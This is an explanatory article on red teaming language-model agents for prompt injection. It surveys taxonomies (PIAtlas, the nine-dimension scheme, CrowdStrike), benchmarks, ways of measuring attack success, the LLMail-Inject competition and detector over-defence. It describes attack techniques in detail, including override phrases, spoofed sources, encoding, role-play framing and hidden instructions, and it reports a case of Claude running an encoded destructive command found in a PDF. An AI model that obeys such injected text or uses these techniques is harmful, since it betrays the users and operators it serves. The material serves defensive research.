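# Red teaming AI systems for prompt injection: boundary mimicry, indirect injection and composite attacks

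## Prompt injection, red teaming and how success is counted

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model. The attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction, against the intent of the software's operator or user. Many of these systems are now agents, which use tools and take several steps to carry out a task, such as sorting a mailbox or changing a program's code. An injection can therefore cause harmful actions as well as bad text, for example by making an agent forward a private file. In red teaming, developers and outside researchers attack these systems and count how often they succeed.

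### What the model reads

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, predicting each from the text before it, which is called the context. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt-injection techniques, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the context as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), u is the user's message, and d is everything else, including retrieved documents, web pages, tool results and notes kept in memory. The model should take its instructions from s and u and treat d only as material to work on.

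Nothing inside the model enforces that division. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field such as a username and a careless program runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database engine can never run the data. A language model offers no such separation, because for it "there is only ever 'next token'". Chat software labels each message with its role, but the labels reach the model as more tokens in the same sequence, and the model's tendency to follow them comes from training. David C therefore expects that developers may never fully eliminate the vulnerability.

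What developers can do is decide which text ought to win and train the model accordingly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, gives this order, from most authority to least:

| Level | Where the text comes from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the document itself, which no message can override |
| System | OpenAI, through the document or through system messages |
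| Developer | The company that builds an application on the model |
| User | The person who uses the application |
| Guideline | Defaults in the document that context alone can override |
| No authority | Tool results, the model's own earlier messages, quoted text, attachments, images |

An operator's system prompt, as the term is usually used, is at the developer level in this ranking. Damianakis and Psounis compared several vendors' documents and arrived at a similar ranking, though vendors disagree about where to place the model's own earlier turns.

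The bottom row has an important exception, because users can delegate authority to a document, sometimes without saying so. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to follow the instructions in the project's README file, and OpenAI wants the model to do so when the user clearly intends it and the risk is low. The model has to judge which instructions meet those conditions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the whole scheme as a target and explicitly does not claim that current models meet it perfectly.

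### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the injected text in a message to break the operator's rules. In an indirect injection, the attacker places the text in material that the system will read, such as an email, web page, document or tool result, and needs no access to the system.

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to read an invoice and report the total, but the supplier has added a request in the small print that any AI reading the page report a different figure. The injection fails if the agent reports the true total and succeeds if it reports the false figure, in which case the clerk may see no sign of it.

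Whether an injected instruction is an attack depends on its context as well as its wording. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, consider a document with a line that asks the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. A user who wants a summary expects the agent to treat that line as content, but if the user has told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the line is a legitimate command. Similarly, an email that asks for details of a share offering may be routine from a colleague and an attack from a stranger. Chang and colleagues therefore classify an injected instruction only together with the user's task and the system around it, and a fair test has to specify all three.

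### Injection and jailbreaking

People often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, and even specialists define them differently. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get content that the model's safety training taught it to refuse. They define an injection by its method, in which attacker-written text overrides the instructions of an operator or user. Under these definitions the two categories overlap, but neither contains the other. An attacker who makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor has carried out an injection but not a jailbreak, since the request isn't harmful. Getting forbidden content from a model with no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there is no instruction to override. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead classify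 jailbreaks as a type of direct injection.

The first scheme is more useful for testing because it makes clear that a good result on one problem does not carry over to the other, a point Shi and colleagues also make. A model that never produces offensive or dangerous content could still obey an injected instruction to forward an email, since forwarding email is an ordinary request.

### From translation tricks to agents

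The security company Preamble privately reported the weakness now called prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The weakness became public that September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, abandoned a translation task because the text to translate contained an instruction to do so. Willison proposed the name the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and pointed out that developers were building products by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string.

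Two months later, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) measured the effect on GPT-3 with simple handwritten attacks. These aimed to make the model print a string of the attacker's choosing (goal hijacking) or reveal the application's instructions (prompt leaking). Across 35 application prompts, the headline success rates were 58.6% for hijacking and 23.6% for leaking. The hijacking rate was only 13.8% on text-ada-001, the weakest of the five models compared, so a better model was no safer. All of these models are long obsolete. The attacks were direct, and most used an override phrase, a plain command to disregard earlier instructions.

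Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, for attacks that place instructions in content the model reads rather than typing them into the chat. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. Bing Chat had a browser sidebar that could read whatever page the user had open, and they found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user could not see them. They also warned that an injection could copy itself from one mailbox to the next through assistants that both read and send email.

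Products of that kind soon arrived. Damianakis and Psounis list exploits including a 2025 flaw that let attackers take data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything, another from the same year that let them run code through GitHub Copilot, and an account takeover in an agent-operated browser.

### What a test contains

Red teaming means attacking a system in its owner's interest, to find failures before a real attacker does. People can do it by hand or use programs to do it at scale. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind continuously run a suite of automated attacks against past, current and upcoming versions of the Gemini models.

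The unit of prompt injection red teaming is the scenario, which consists of a user task, an attacker's goal, and a system in which both are run. In one of DeepMind's scenarios, a user asks for a summary of unread emails, one of which the attacker sent. The context also holds private information, which the researchers made up for the test. The attacker wants the model to send this information out by calling a particular function.

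Benchmarks are published collections of scenarios. *AgentDojo* (2024), which later studies often reuse, has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), it simulates office work, banking, travel booking and team chat, and each simulation has marked places, such as the body of an email, where the tester can insert an injection. AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as if it were an honest user's request, to check whether the agent can carry it out. If an agent cannot make a bank transfer when its own user asks for one, its failure to make the attacker's transfer is not evidence of security.

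### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

The cleanest way to count successes is with a program that checks what happened. DeepMind's check for the email scenario returns 1 if the model's output contains the target function call, with the private data in the correct format, and 0 otherwise. AgentDojo's checks test the state of the simulated world after the agent has finished, such as whether money was transferred or a message was sent.

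*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) combines several yes/no checks on the agent's tool calls and outgoing emails into two formulas, one for whether the agent completed the user's task and one for whether the attack succeeded. An agent can do both, so a tester who checked only whether the user's task failed would miss some successful attacks.

Programs are bad at assessing free text, so to decide whether a summary misleads its reader, testers usually use a judge model, a second language model that answers questions about the first one's behaviour. *Beyond Instruction Override* shows its judge only the relevant passage, such as the body of one email, and asks it the same yes/no question three times, taking the majority answer. *INFUSE* (2026) gives its judge the full record of the run, and also uses a program that verifies the task and a set of simple rules that look for traces of the attack.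 Its judge model was also one of the models under test, so the study used judges from other model families and blinded human reviewers to check for favouritism.

*On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared its judge with the majority vote of three experts on 300 records and found agreement of 91% to 93%, depending on the type of attack. That agreement is high enough to distinguish a system that fails 50% of the time from one that fails 10% of the time, but too low to reliably distinguish failure rates of 1% and 3%.

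A larger source of variation is how testers define success. In *INFUSE*, an agent is compromised only if the injected text influences what it does or decides, so an agent that notices an injection, quotes it and declines it does not count. *LivePI* (2026) uses a judge to give two verdicts: whether the agent followed the injected instruction or took concrete steps towards it, and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. A half-finished theft counts only on the first measure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a large public competition, sets a harder condition for the attacker. In 34 of its 41 scenarios, a judge model also scores the agent's visible reply, and the attack fails unless that reply conceals both the injection and the harmful action. The attack is therefore recorded as a failure if the agent carries out the harmful action but tells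 the user about it.

Attack success rates can also be low because agents fail to act. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports trials in which no attack succeeded under the default system prompt. According to the trial records, some of this apparent resistance was hesitation, since agents had often put off financial actions because details were missing. A prompt that gave the agent more autonomy reduced this inaction.

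### Success rates

The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), which has two common forms. The ASR per attempt is the number of successful attempts divided by all attempts. The ASR per scenario is the share of scenarios that the attacker broke at least once. The two are equal with one attempt per scenario but can differ widely with more. If an attacker makes 20 attempts at each of ten scenarios and ten of the 200 attempts succeed, the ASR per attempt is 5%. The ASR per scenario is 10% if all ten successes fall in one scenario and 100% if each scenario has one success. Reporting only the 5% doesn't distinguish these cases, and the gap between the two measures usually widens as attackers get more attempts.

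It also matters whether a test is static or adaptive. A static test replays a fixed set of injections, while an adaptive test lets the attacker change the injection after seeing how the target responds, as a real attacker would. Shi and colleagues found that many defences that did well on their static set failed against slightly modified attacks.

Behind all of these choices lies a mismatch between what a defender wants to know and what a test can measure. Damianakis and Psounis define the attacker's aim as finding the text x with the highest chance of success:

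sup over x of Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = True],

where R is the model's response and O the attacker's objective. A measured ASR per attempt is an average over the texts that the testers happened to try, and an average can sit far below the maximum. Trying everything is hopeless. By Damianakis and Psounis's estimate, there are about 10^250 possible injections of just 50 tokens. Testers must sample, and a big sample need not be a varied one: Chang and colleagues warn that thousands of test cases may exercise only a handful of distinct attack properties. A developer could report an ASR near zero, with every attempt counted correctly, for a system that would fall to the first attacker who tried something different. What, then, does a low success rate show if the tests behind it were narrow?

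## How injections are classified for testing

A low success rate is evidence only about the types of attack the testers tried. To see which types they missed, they need a list of attack types. Suppose a team has run 10,000 injections against its email assistant, all of them rewordings of an order to forward a message. The team won't see this in its records unless someone has labelled each injection by type.

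Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than twenty public prompt-injection datasets and found that none used a standard set of attack categories. Some only mark each text as an attack or not, while others include free-form descriptions of the technique. Two teams that use different datasets therefore cannot easily tell how much their tests overlap.

Two schemes from autumn 2026 are attempts at a common vocabulary. PIAtlas, the central taxonomy in Damianakis and Psounis's October survey, sorts injections by how the text is built. Chang and colleagues' November scheme also covers the context of the attack.

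### Six things an attacker can change

Damianakis and Psounis hold the attacker's request fixed and classify injections by what else in the text could be changed to make the model comply. In their running example, the attacker wants an email assistant to send meeting notes to an outside address. They describe the model as making six decisions about such a text: what it says, who it comes from, how it ranks against earlier instructions, whether there is good reason to comply, whether the request suits the situation, and what form the answer should take. This is a simplified account of behaviour, and they don't claim that a network contains six such steps. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and each part defines a class of injection.

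| Class | What the attacker changes | Property of the model that it exploits | Defences aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Training to follow instructions, and weak separation of instructions from data | Training on the authority ranking; detecting drift away from the user's task |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Learned trust in the format of a conversation | Delimiting or marking untrusted text |
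| Obfuscation | Legibility | Ability to read encoded, translated or reworded text that filters and safety training mostly miss | Decoding text before checking it; filters for encoded or improbable text |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Susceptibility to social pressure, learned from human writing, and trained helpfulness | Training against persuasion; verifying claims of authority outside the prompt |
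| Scenario framing | The situation, meaning the world or role | Compliance that depends on the usual assistant setting, and skill at role-play | Training for the same behaviour in every setting; limits on personas |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Trained response formats, and a tendency to continue once past the point of refusal | Checking outputs; restricting who can write the start of a reply; validating formats |

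In the meeting-notes case, the attacker might order the assistant to send the notes, which is instruction manipulation. Making the order look like a notice from the software is structural spoofing, or boundary mimicry. Writing it in a language that the filters handle badly is obfuscation. The attacker could also claim that a manager needs the notes before a deadline (social engineering) or that the assistant is running in a test environment (scenario framing). Demanding that the reply open with a confirmation is output coercion.

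The classes apply to stretches of text, so one injection can belong to several. Damianakis and Psounis compare this to chemistry, where each element has one place in the periodic table but a molecule can combine several elements. They settle borderline cases mostly by which part the words change. A claim of authority is structural spoofing if a fake label or tool result conveys it, and social engineering if ordinary prose does. Fabricating an earlier statement by the assistant is structural spoofing, while dictating what it must say next is output coercion.

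The classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Obfuscation has the most techniques, with eight, and output coercion has the fewest, with three. An override phrase, for example, is one of several sub-techniques of what Damianakis and Psounis call override, a technique in the instruction manipulation class.

By design, the PIAtlas taxonomy leaves out three things: how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants, and how the attacker found the wording. An attacker can change any of these without changing how the injection is constructed. Leaving them out keeps the scheme simple but omits much of what makes real attacks work. Damianakis and Psounis analysed thirteen publicly disclosed incidents and found that the key trick was often how the text was delivered. In an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser, for instance, the attacker hid a plain instruction to the agent behind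 a spoiler tag on Reddit. PIAtlas records this only as instruction manipulation.

### The corpus and its labels

To test the taxonomy on real data, Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets into one corpus. The sources held 868,374 records, almost half of them exact duplicates, and removing these left 444,498 distinct attack instructions. The corpus is less varied than its size suggests, because five sixths of it comes from LLMail-Inject, a competition to attack a simulated email assistant, and a family of games in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. Some of the game entries are not attacks.

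They then chose 8,663 records to label, aiming for coverage. These were all 4,663 templates (attack texts with the specific request removed) from thirteen benchmarks and a random sample of 4,000 records from LLMail-Inject. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, assigned the labels and quoted the words that supported each one. Damianakis separately labelled 300 of the records without seeing the model's labels or the source of each text.

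The F1 score for agreement between the model and the human was 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and the score falls when the model adds labels the human did not give or misses labels the human gave. The model and the human assigned exactly the same set of classes to 87% of the records, but exactly the same set of techniques to only 56%. Conclusions about classes are therefore more reliable than conclusions about any single technique.

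The reference labels also come from one person, who helped write the rules. The scores show that a model can apply those rules much as one of their authors intended. It is still unknown whether two outside testers would agree with each other.

### Nine dimensions that matter to a defence

Chang and colleagues classify injections from the defender's side, using nine properties with two possible values each. Each property must capture a distinction that no other property fully expresses. Changing its value must also materially affect whether an existing defence can deal with the attack, what the defence has to observe, where it has to intervene, or what it has to assume.

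| Dimension | What it records | Why it matters to a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Source label | Whether the system's policy treats the source of the injection as trusted | Restrictions on untrusted sources miss an injection in a trusted one |
| Fragmentation | Whether one input holds the whole attack or several inputs each hold a part | A filter that checks inputs one by one may find nothing wrong with any of them |
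| Presentation visibility | Whether the injection appears in the view that a person would inspect | Human review depends on seeing what the model reads |
| Instruction interpretability | Whether a reviewer who sees the text can understand it without decoding or translating it | The model may understand text that a reviewer or detector cannot |
| Conditionality | Whether the instruction applies only under a stated condition | A trial run that does not meet the condition will not trigger the attack |
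| Agent state modification | Whether the attack aims to change what the agent keeps for later tasks, such as its memory | Removing the original text may not undo the change |
| Topic relation | Whether the attack concerns the same subject as the user's task | A detector must tell an on-topic injection from legitimate content |
| Intended effect | Whether the attack aims to change which actions the agent takes, or only their details and the content of its answer | A check on the type of action will pass a payment to the wrong account |
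| Original-task completion | Whether the attacker wants the user's task completed correctly | A correct answer does not rule out a harmful side effect |

An assistant with long-term memory shows how agent state modification meets the second condition for a dimension. An information-flow defence limits how far untrusted content can influence sensitive actions, so it can stop an injected email from causing an immediate transfer of data. But if the email gets a rule into the assistant's memory, the rule may return in a later session as trusted guidance, and the defence can no longer trace it to the email. The developer then also needs controls on what the assistant writes to memory and how it reuses what it has stored.

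Testers cannot assign most of these labels from the injected text alone. Topic relation, intended effect and original-task completion depend on what the user asked for. The source label depends on the system's trust policy, and whether a text is visible or hidden depends on the screen that displays it. Interpretability depends on the reviewer, since not every reviewer can read a sentence in Polish. Chang and colleagues ask testers to state which reviewer they have in mind.

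Three of the labels (agent state modification, intended effect and original-task completion) describe what the attacker intended, regardless of what the agent did. An attack designed to leave the user's task intact keeps that label even when a weak model fails at the task. Otherwise the same test case would change category from one model to the next, and testers could not compare the coverage of two test runs.

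Nine two-way properties give 2^9 = 512 possible combinations. Chang and colleagues wrote an example of each for a single email assistant, and used the scheme to look for combinations that existing benchmarks never test. They don't claim that nine properties are enough. They suggest that systems which take images and audio may need another for the medium of the injection, and that groups of agents may need one for whether the injection spreads.

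They also tried to automate the labelling. They used simple rules to label fragmentation and interpretability, and a judge model to label six other dimensions where the necessary information was available. They left out the source label because the benchmarks do not specify which sources a system trusts. Labelling 1,049 test cases with GPT-5.6-Luna, the cheapest of the four OpenAI models they compared, cost $0.91.

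Cost is evidently no obstacle, but some of the definitions are hard to apply. In one case, the user asked an agent to pay a bill, and the injection instructed it to make a separate transfer that would reveal which music service the user subscribed to. The judge model labeled the injection on-topic because both tasks involved payments, but the human label was off-topic because paying the bill and leaking the information were different objectives. Chang and colleagues count booking a flight and booking a hotel as different topics, and they expect developers to define topics more precisely for their own applications. Two companies could therefore report the same coverage of on-topic attacks while using different definitions of "on-topic".

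### One attack under both schemes

Both papers classify a 2024 attack on Claude, Anthropic's model, while it was operating a computer. The user asked Claude to follow the setup instructions in a PDF, which contained a destructive command. Claude refused the command in plain form but carried out an encoded version.

Damianakis and Psounis find three classes in the text. The direct order is instruction manipulation, the encoding is obfuscation, and the false claim that the computer was a security-testing environment is scenario framing. Chang and colleagues label the text as an attack from one untrusted source, visible to the user but unreadable without decoding. They also call it on-topic and task-preserving, because the command was disguised as part of the setup the user had requested.

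The two descriptions overlap only on the encoding. The nine dimensions don't cover the false claim about a testing environment, so a tester who used them alone might never vary the pretext in an injection. PIAtlas doesn't cover how well the command fits the user's request, which matters because a defence that checks for departures from the user's task could easily accept a setup command during a setup task.

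The schemes also classify some of the same attacks differently. Chang and colleagues classify an instruction in a web page's HTML comments as hidden, while Damianakis and Psounis treat the comment as a delivery method that does not affect the attack's class. PIAtlas classifies invisible Unicode characters as obfuscation because they reach the model in altered form. Chang and colleagues classify one such attack as hidden but directly interpretable, since a person can read the text once it is revealed. So a tester cannot convert results from one scheme to the other with a simple lookup table.

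Their scope differs too. Chang and colleagues cover only indirect injection, whereas PIAtlas applies the same six classes to direct and indirect attacks.

### The standards bodies and CrowdStrike's list

Most organisations will first meet prompt injection in a broader security framework. According to Damianakis and Psounis, who compared their taxonomy with 44 earlier schemes, the best-known frameworks mainly classify other things:

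- OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, describes injections in its 2026 list by the surface they arrive through, how they spread, and how the text is encoded.
- NIST, the US standards agency, organises attacks by the attacker's objective and the capabilities the attacker needs.
- MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, arranges techniques under the tactics they serve. How the text is built appears in three named techniques and in a list of jailbreak strategies.

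ATLAS has a category for structural spoofing, but OWASP and NIST do not. These frameworks serve purposes such as ranking risks and describing the course of an attack, so the omission isn't necessarily a defect. Still, a team could work carefully through the OWASP entry and never test a forged tool result. HiddenLayer, a security company with its own taxonomy, also considers OWASP and ATLAS useful at a high level but too coarse to guide prompt-level defences.

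CrowdStrike, another security company, has the most detailed scheme. Its *What is prompt injection?* explains that each entry in its list has either an IM code, for the delivery method, or a PT code, for the prompting technique. A single incident can therefore carry several codes. An instruction in a retrieved PDF that falsely claims to come from the compliance department would have one code for the PDF and another for the claim. Unlike PIAtlas, this scheme classifies delivery, and it does so separately from wording.

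CrowdStrike places four broad classes above the codes: overt, indirect, social or cognitive, and evasive. These classes are easy to teach but awkward to use for counting tests. "Indirect" refers to the route an injection takes and the other three to its wording, so a team could count a blunt command in a web page as both indirect and overt.

A coverage figure means little without the version of CrowdStrike's technique list it is based on, because the list's length varies between versions. CrowdStrike (2026) announced 18 additions in July that took the list past 200 techniques. One version of its downloadable poster, *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*, gives the total as 185 or more, and another gives 220 or more. A team that had tested 150 techniques would have covered about 81% of a 185-item list but about 68% of a 220-item one.

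### Are six classes enough?

The main evidence that PIAtlas needs no seventh class is that none of the 1,488 categories Damianakis and Psounis took from the 44 earlier schemes required one. They assigned 779 to at least one of the six classes and judged that the other 709 concerned something else, such as delivery or the attacker's goal.

That result is less conclusive than it sounds. Nearly half of the categories fell outside the taxonomy's scope, and the people who set that scope also decided which categories fell outside it. Many of the schemes cover the same well-known attacks, so the 1,488 categories amount to far fewer independent tests. Instruction manipulation is also a catch-all class, because every injection contains an instruction and can go there if it matches no other class. An injection that worked in a new way would therefore still receive a label, and the person labelling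 it would have to notice that the label didn't describe how it worked.

CrowdStrike's list offers a small further check, because Damianakis and Psounis did not include it among the 44. CrowdStrike describes five of its July additions in detail, chosen to show how attacks are changing, and all five seem to fit without a new class. A rule that stays dormant until a trigger appears is instruction manipulation, and imitating a system's special markers is structural spoofing. Splitting an instruction into pieces for the model to reassemble is obfuscation, and forbidding the words a model would use to refuse is output coercion. The fifth addition, in which a user unknowingly copies an attacker's text into a trusted workspace, concerns delivery.

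Damianakis and Psounis also checked whether their labels match patterns in the text. They used a language model to convert each benchmark template into a vector, clustered the vectors without using the labels, and compared the clusters with the sets of techniques they had assigned. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement was 0.51 when they told the model to represent rhetorical strategy instead of topic. Grouping the templates by benchmark scored 0.40. A template's wording evidently depends partly on how the injection is built and partly on the style of the benchmark it comes from. Templates from different benchmarks almost never landed in the same cluster, even when they used identical techniques. The experiment supports the general approach of classifying injections by how they are built, but it provides little evidence on whether there should be six classes.

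Damianakis and Psounis call their count of six classes a heuristic approximation, "not a proven or final number". They write that social engineering and scenario framing could reasonably be merged, though this would lose the difference between a reason to comply and a changed situation. They would add a class only for attacks that work through a part of the text none of the six covers, appear in at least three independent public sources and need a distinct kind of defence. These conditions keep the taxonomy stable, but a new mechanism would have to become fairly well known before it got its own class.

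The six classes are most reliable for finding what a test set omits. A set with no scenario framing has a definite gap, however many classes there really are. Covering all six classes is much weaker evidence that a set is complete, because a team can do so with six injections and leave 28 of the 34 techniques untried.

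## Why testing "ignore previous instructions" shows little

PIAtlas sorts 34 techniques into six classes. A red team that tests only override phrases has tried one of those techniques, however many wordings it uses.

Attackers also seem able to succeed without that technique. Override is not among the techniques Damianakis and Psounis list for the thirteen disclosed incidents they analysed. Seven of the attacks gave the model a command without mentioning its earlier instructions. The others presented the request as a routine step or phrased it indirectly, for instance as a general rule or an aside to the agent. In the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the text addressed the email's human recipient and never mentioned AI, so the injection classifier missed it. Thirteen incidents are a small sample, and security researchers rather than criminals demonstrated them. But going by the listed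 techniques, a filter that looked only for override phrases would have missed all thirteen.

### Well-known templates on current models

Other famous attack texts have also become much less effective. AgentDojo's standard template poses as an important message from the user and asks the agent to do one more thing before the task. It therefore combines instruction manipulation, structural spoofing and social engineering, without using an override phrase.

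*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of automated red teaming, tried the "ignore previous instructions" template once in each scenario. It succeeded in 10.4% of about 950 scenarios on Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, and 4.1% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. An earlier study reported 30.7% for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, but used a different setup, so better models may not account for the whole drop. The Haiku figure is also imprecise because it represents 4 of 97 sampled scenarios, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%.

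The averages combine very different results from AgentDojo's four simulated settings. On Qwen3.6-35B, the template succeeded in 24.6% of the banking, travel and team chat scenarios combined, but in almost none of the office work scenarios, which make up 560 of the 949. A bank that relied on the overall average of 10.4% would underestimate its exposure to this template, which has been public since 2024.

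Damianakis and Psounis also tried the template, unchanged, on the 41 scenarios from the public competition described earlier, and it succeeded in none. Most of those scenarios also require the agent to conceal the attack, which makes them harder. A model can resist a fixed text because the text fits the situation badly, so its resistance is weak evidence that it would resist a text written for that situation. Qwen3.6-35B resisted AgentDojo's template in about 90% of scenarios, but an automated attacker that could rewrite the template after each failure, up to 600 times, succeeded in 68%.

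The static test did not include an override phrase on its own. Such a phrase would probably succeed less often than AgentDojo's template, because the phrase is better known and gives the model no reason to comply. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Damianakis and Psounis quote, warns that fixed datasets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

### What common benchmarks leave out

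Replacing a team's override phrases with a published benchmark broadens the test, but often only slightly. The table shows the classes that Damianakis and Psounis found in six of the benchmarks they labelled. Researchers often use the first four to evaluate defences for agents, and the last two are broader sets included for comparison. The figures are percentages of each benchmark's templates, and a template can belong to several classes.

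| Benchmark | Templates | Instruction manipulation | Structural spoofing | Obfuscation | Social engineering | Scenario framing | Output coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 36 | 100 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 100 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ASB (Agent Security Bench) | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 99 | 33 | 5 | 82 | 51 | 5 |
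| CyberSecEval 2 and 3 | 154 | 92 | 13 | 18 | 27 | 26 | 14 |

The four agent benchmarks cover two to four classes each, if a class counts only when it includes at least 5% of a benchmark's templates. None of them contains scenario framing, so a defence could fail against every role-play injection and still get a perfect score on all four. ASB's 2,000 templates are five wrappers, each combined with 400 tool names. AgentDojo's count of four is generous because it includes obfuscation, which only three of its 36 templates use.

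A benchmark that tests only instruction manipulation and structural spoofing still covers much of what has worked on real products. Instruction manipulation appears in all thirteen of the disclosed incidents and structural spoofing in five, while each of the other classes appears in one or two. But many of those products were vulnerable to fairly simple text, so the attackers may not have needed to try anything else.

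### How people attack a live defence

LLMail-Inject, the email competition that supplied much of the PIAtlas corpus, shows what attackers do when simple text fails. It drew 839 participants and 461,640 submissions over two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025 (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025). Each submission was an email to a simulated assistant that could read a mailbox and send messages. A simulated user asked the assistant to summarise recent emails or answer a question about them. The attacker won if the assistant then sent a specified message to a specified address. At the hardest level, the message had to include a confidential figure from another email.

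The organisers protected the assistant with one of several defences, or with all of them at once:

- a text classifier trained to recognise injections
- a judge model that read the emails and looked for injections
- a detector that used the assistant's internal activations to tell whether it had drifted from its task
- spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart

Participants knew how the defences worked. They never saw the assistant's replies, but after each attempt they learned which steps had succeeded, such as getting past the detector or triggering the email tool. Failed attempts carried no penalty, so participants could keep revising.

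*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) reports that 0.814% of submissions completed every step in the first round and 0.337% in the second. These per-attempt rates make the first-round defences look stronger than they were. Among the teams that tried to steal the confidential figure from an assistant running on GPT-4o-mini, 60% eventually beat the text classifier and 17% beat all the defences together. The organisers then strengthened the defences, and in the second round nobody beat the full set on that model.

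The first round also shows why attackers disguised their emails. The assistant called the email tool in response to about 19% of the emails that the defences caught, but only 4% of those that got past them. Blunt text was more likely to trigger the tool call but also more likely to be detected, so attackers had to accept a lower chance of a tool call to get past the defences.

Damianakis and Psounis compared their labelled sample of first-round emails with the benchmark templates. The last column gives the difference after they corrected the model's labels using the human ones.

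| Class | Benchmarks | LLMail-Inject | Corrected difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% | +42 |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% | +59 |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% | +32 |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% | −8 |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% | +5 |

Competition templates, which people wrote against a live defence, are much more likely than benchmark templates to fake the source of their text, disguise its wording or give a reason to comply. They also typically combine more classes of technique. About 77% of benchmark templates use only one or two classes, compared with 23% of competition templates.

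The comparison has several weaknesses. It pools the competition's scenarios and defence levels, so it cannot show which defence led attackers to which technique. The sample over-represents submissions that triggered the email tool, and it comes from a single competition with one main goal, sending an email. The benchmark figures depend heavily on ASB, which supplies 43% of the templates and contains no social engineering. Without ASB, social engineering's share of the benchmarks would be about 52%, and much of the gap in social engineering would disappear. The gaps in structural spoofing and obfuscation would remain large, with benchmark shares of about 32% and 9%.

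The class shares also don't show how often participants used override phrases, because nearly every text in both sets counts as instruction manipulation. But they do show that a test limited to that class would miss most of what these attackers added to it.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also replayed emails from the competition on models that had not taken part. Attacks on GPT-5 had succeeded at most 0.2% of the time on several agent benchmarks, but the replayed emails succeeded 22.8% of the time. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from under 5% to 32%. Nobody adapted the emails to these models, so the replay was also a static test, but with more varied, human-written text. The wording may not explain the whole difference, because the task also changed, and getting a model to send one short email may be easier than achieving many benchmark goals.

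Those models are now old, and some later ones did better. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new injections based on techniques from the competition. With one attempt each and no revision, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2.

### Detectors that learn the words

Many developers use a detector, usually a small classifier, to flag injections before the model reads them. Override phrases are a particularly poor test of a detector because it can pass by recognising a single word.

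Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, measured how often this causes false alarms, a problem they call over-defence. They looked for words much more common in attacks than in harmless text, such as "ignore", and removed irrelevant ones with the help of a language model and three human raters. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words. This dataset, NotInject, contains no attacks, so every alarm is a mistake. Li and Liu also tested the detectors on ordinary harmless text and on real injections.

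| Detector | Trigger-word sentences correctly passed | Ordinary harmless text correctly passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.9% | 26.8% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 5.3% | 34.1% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 56.6% | 86.2% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 87.6% | 90.9% | 53.2% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 99.7% | 95.2% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard, an early detector from Meta, caught almost every attack but let through only three of the 339 harmless sentences containing trigger words. A tester who used only attacks would have thought it excellent. It also flagged nearly three quarters of ordinary text, so trigger words don't fully explain its false alarms. LlamaGuard3, a general safety filter, raised few false alarms because it flagged little text of any kind, including attacks.

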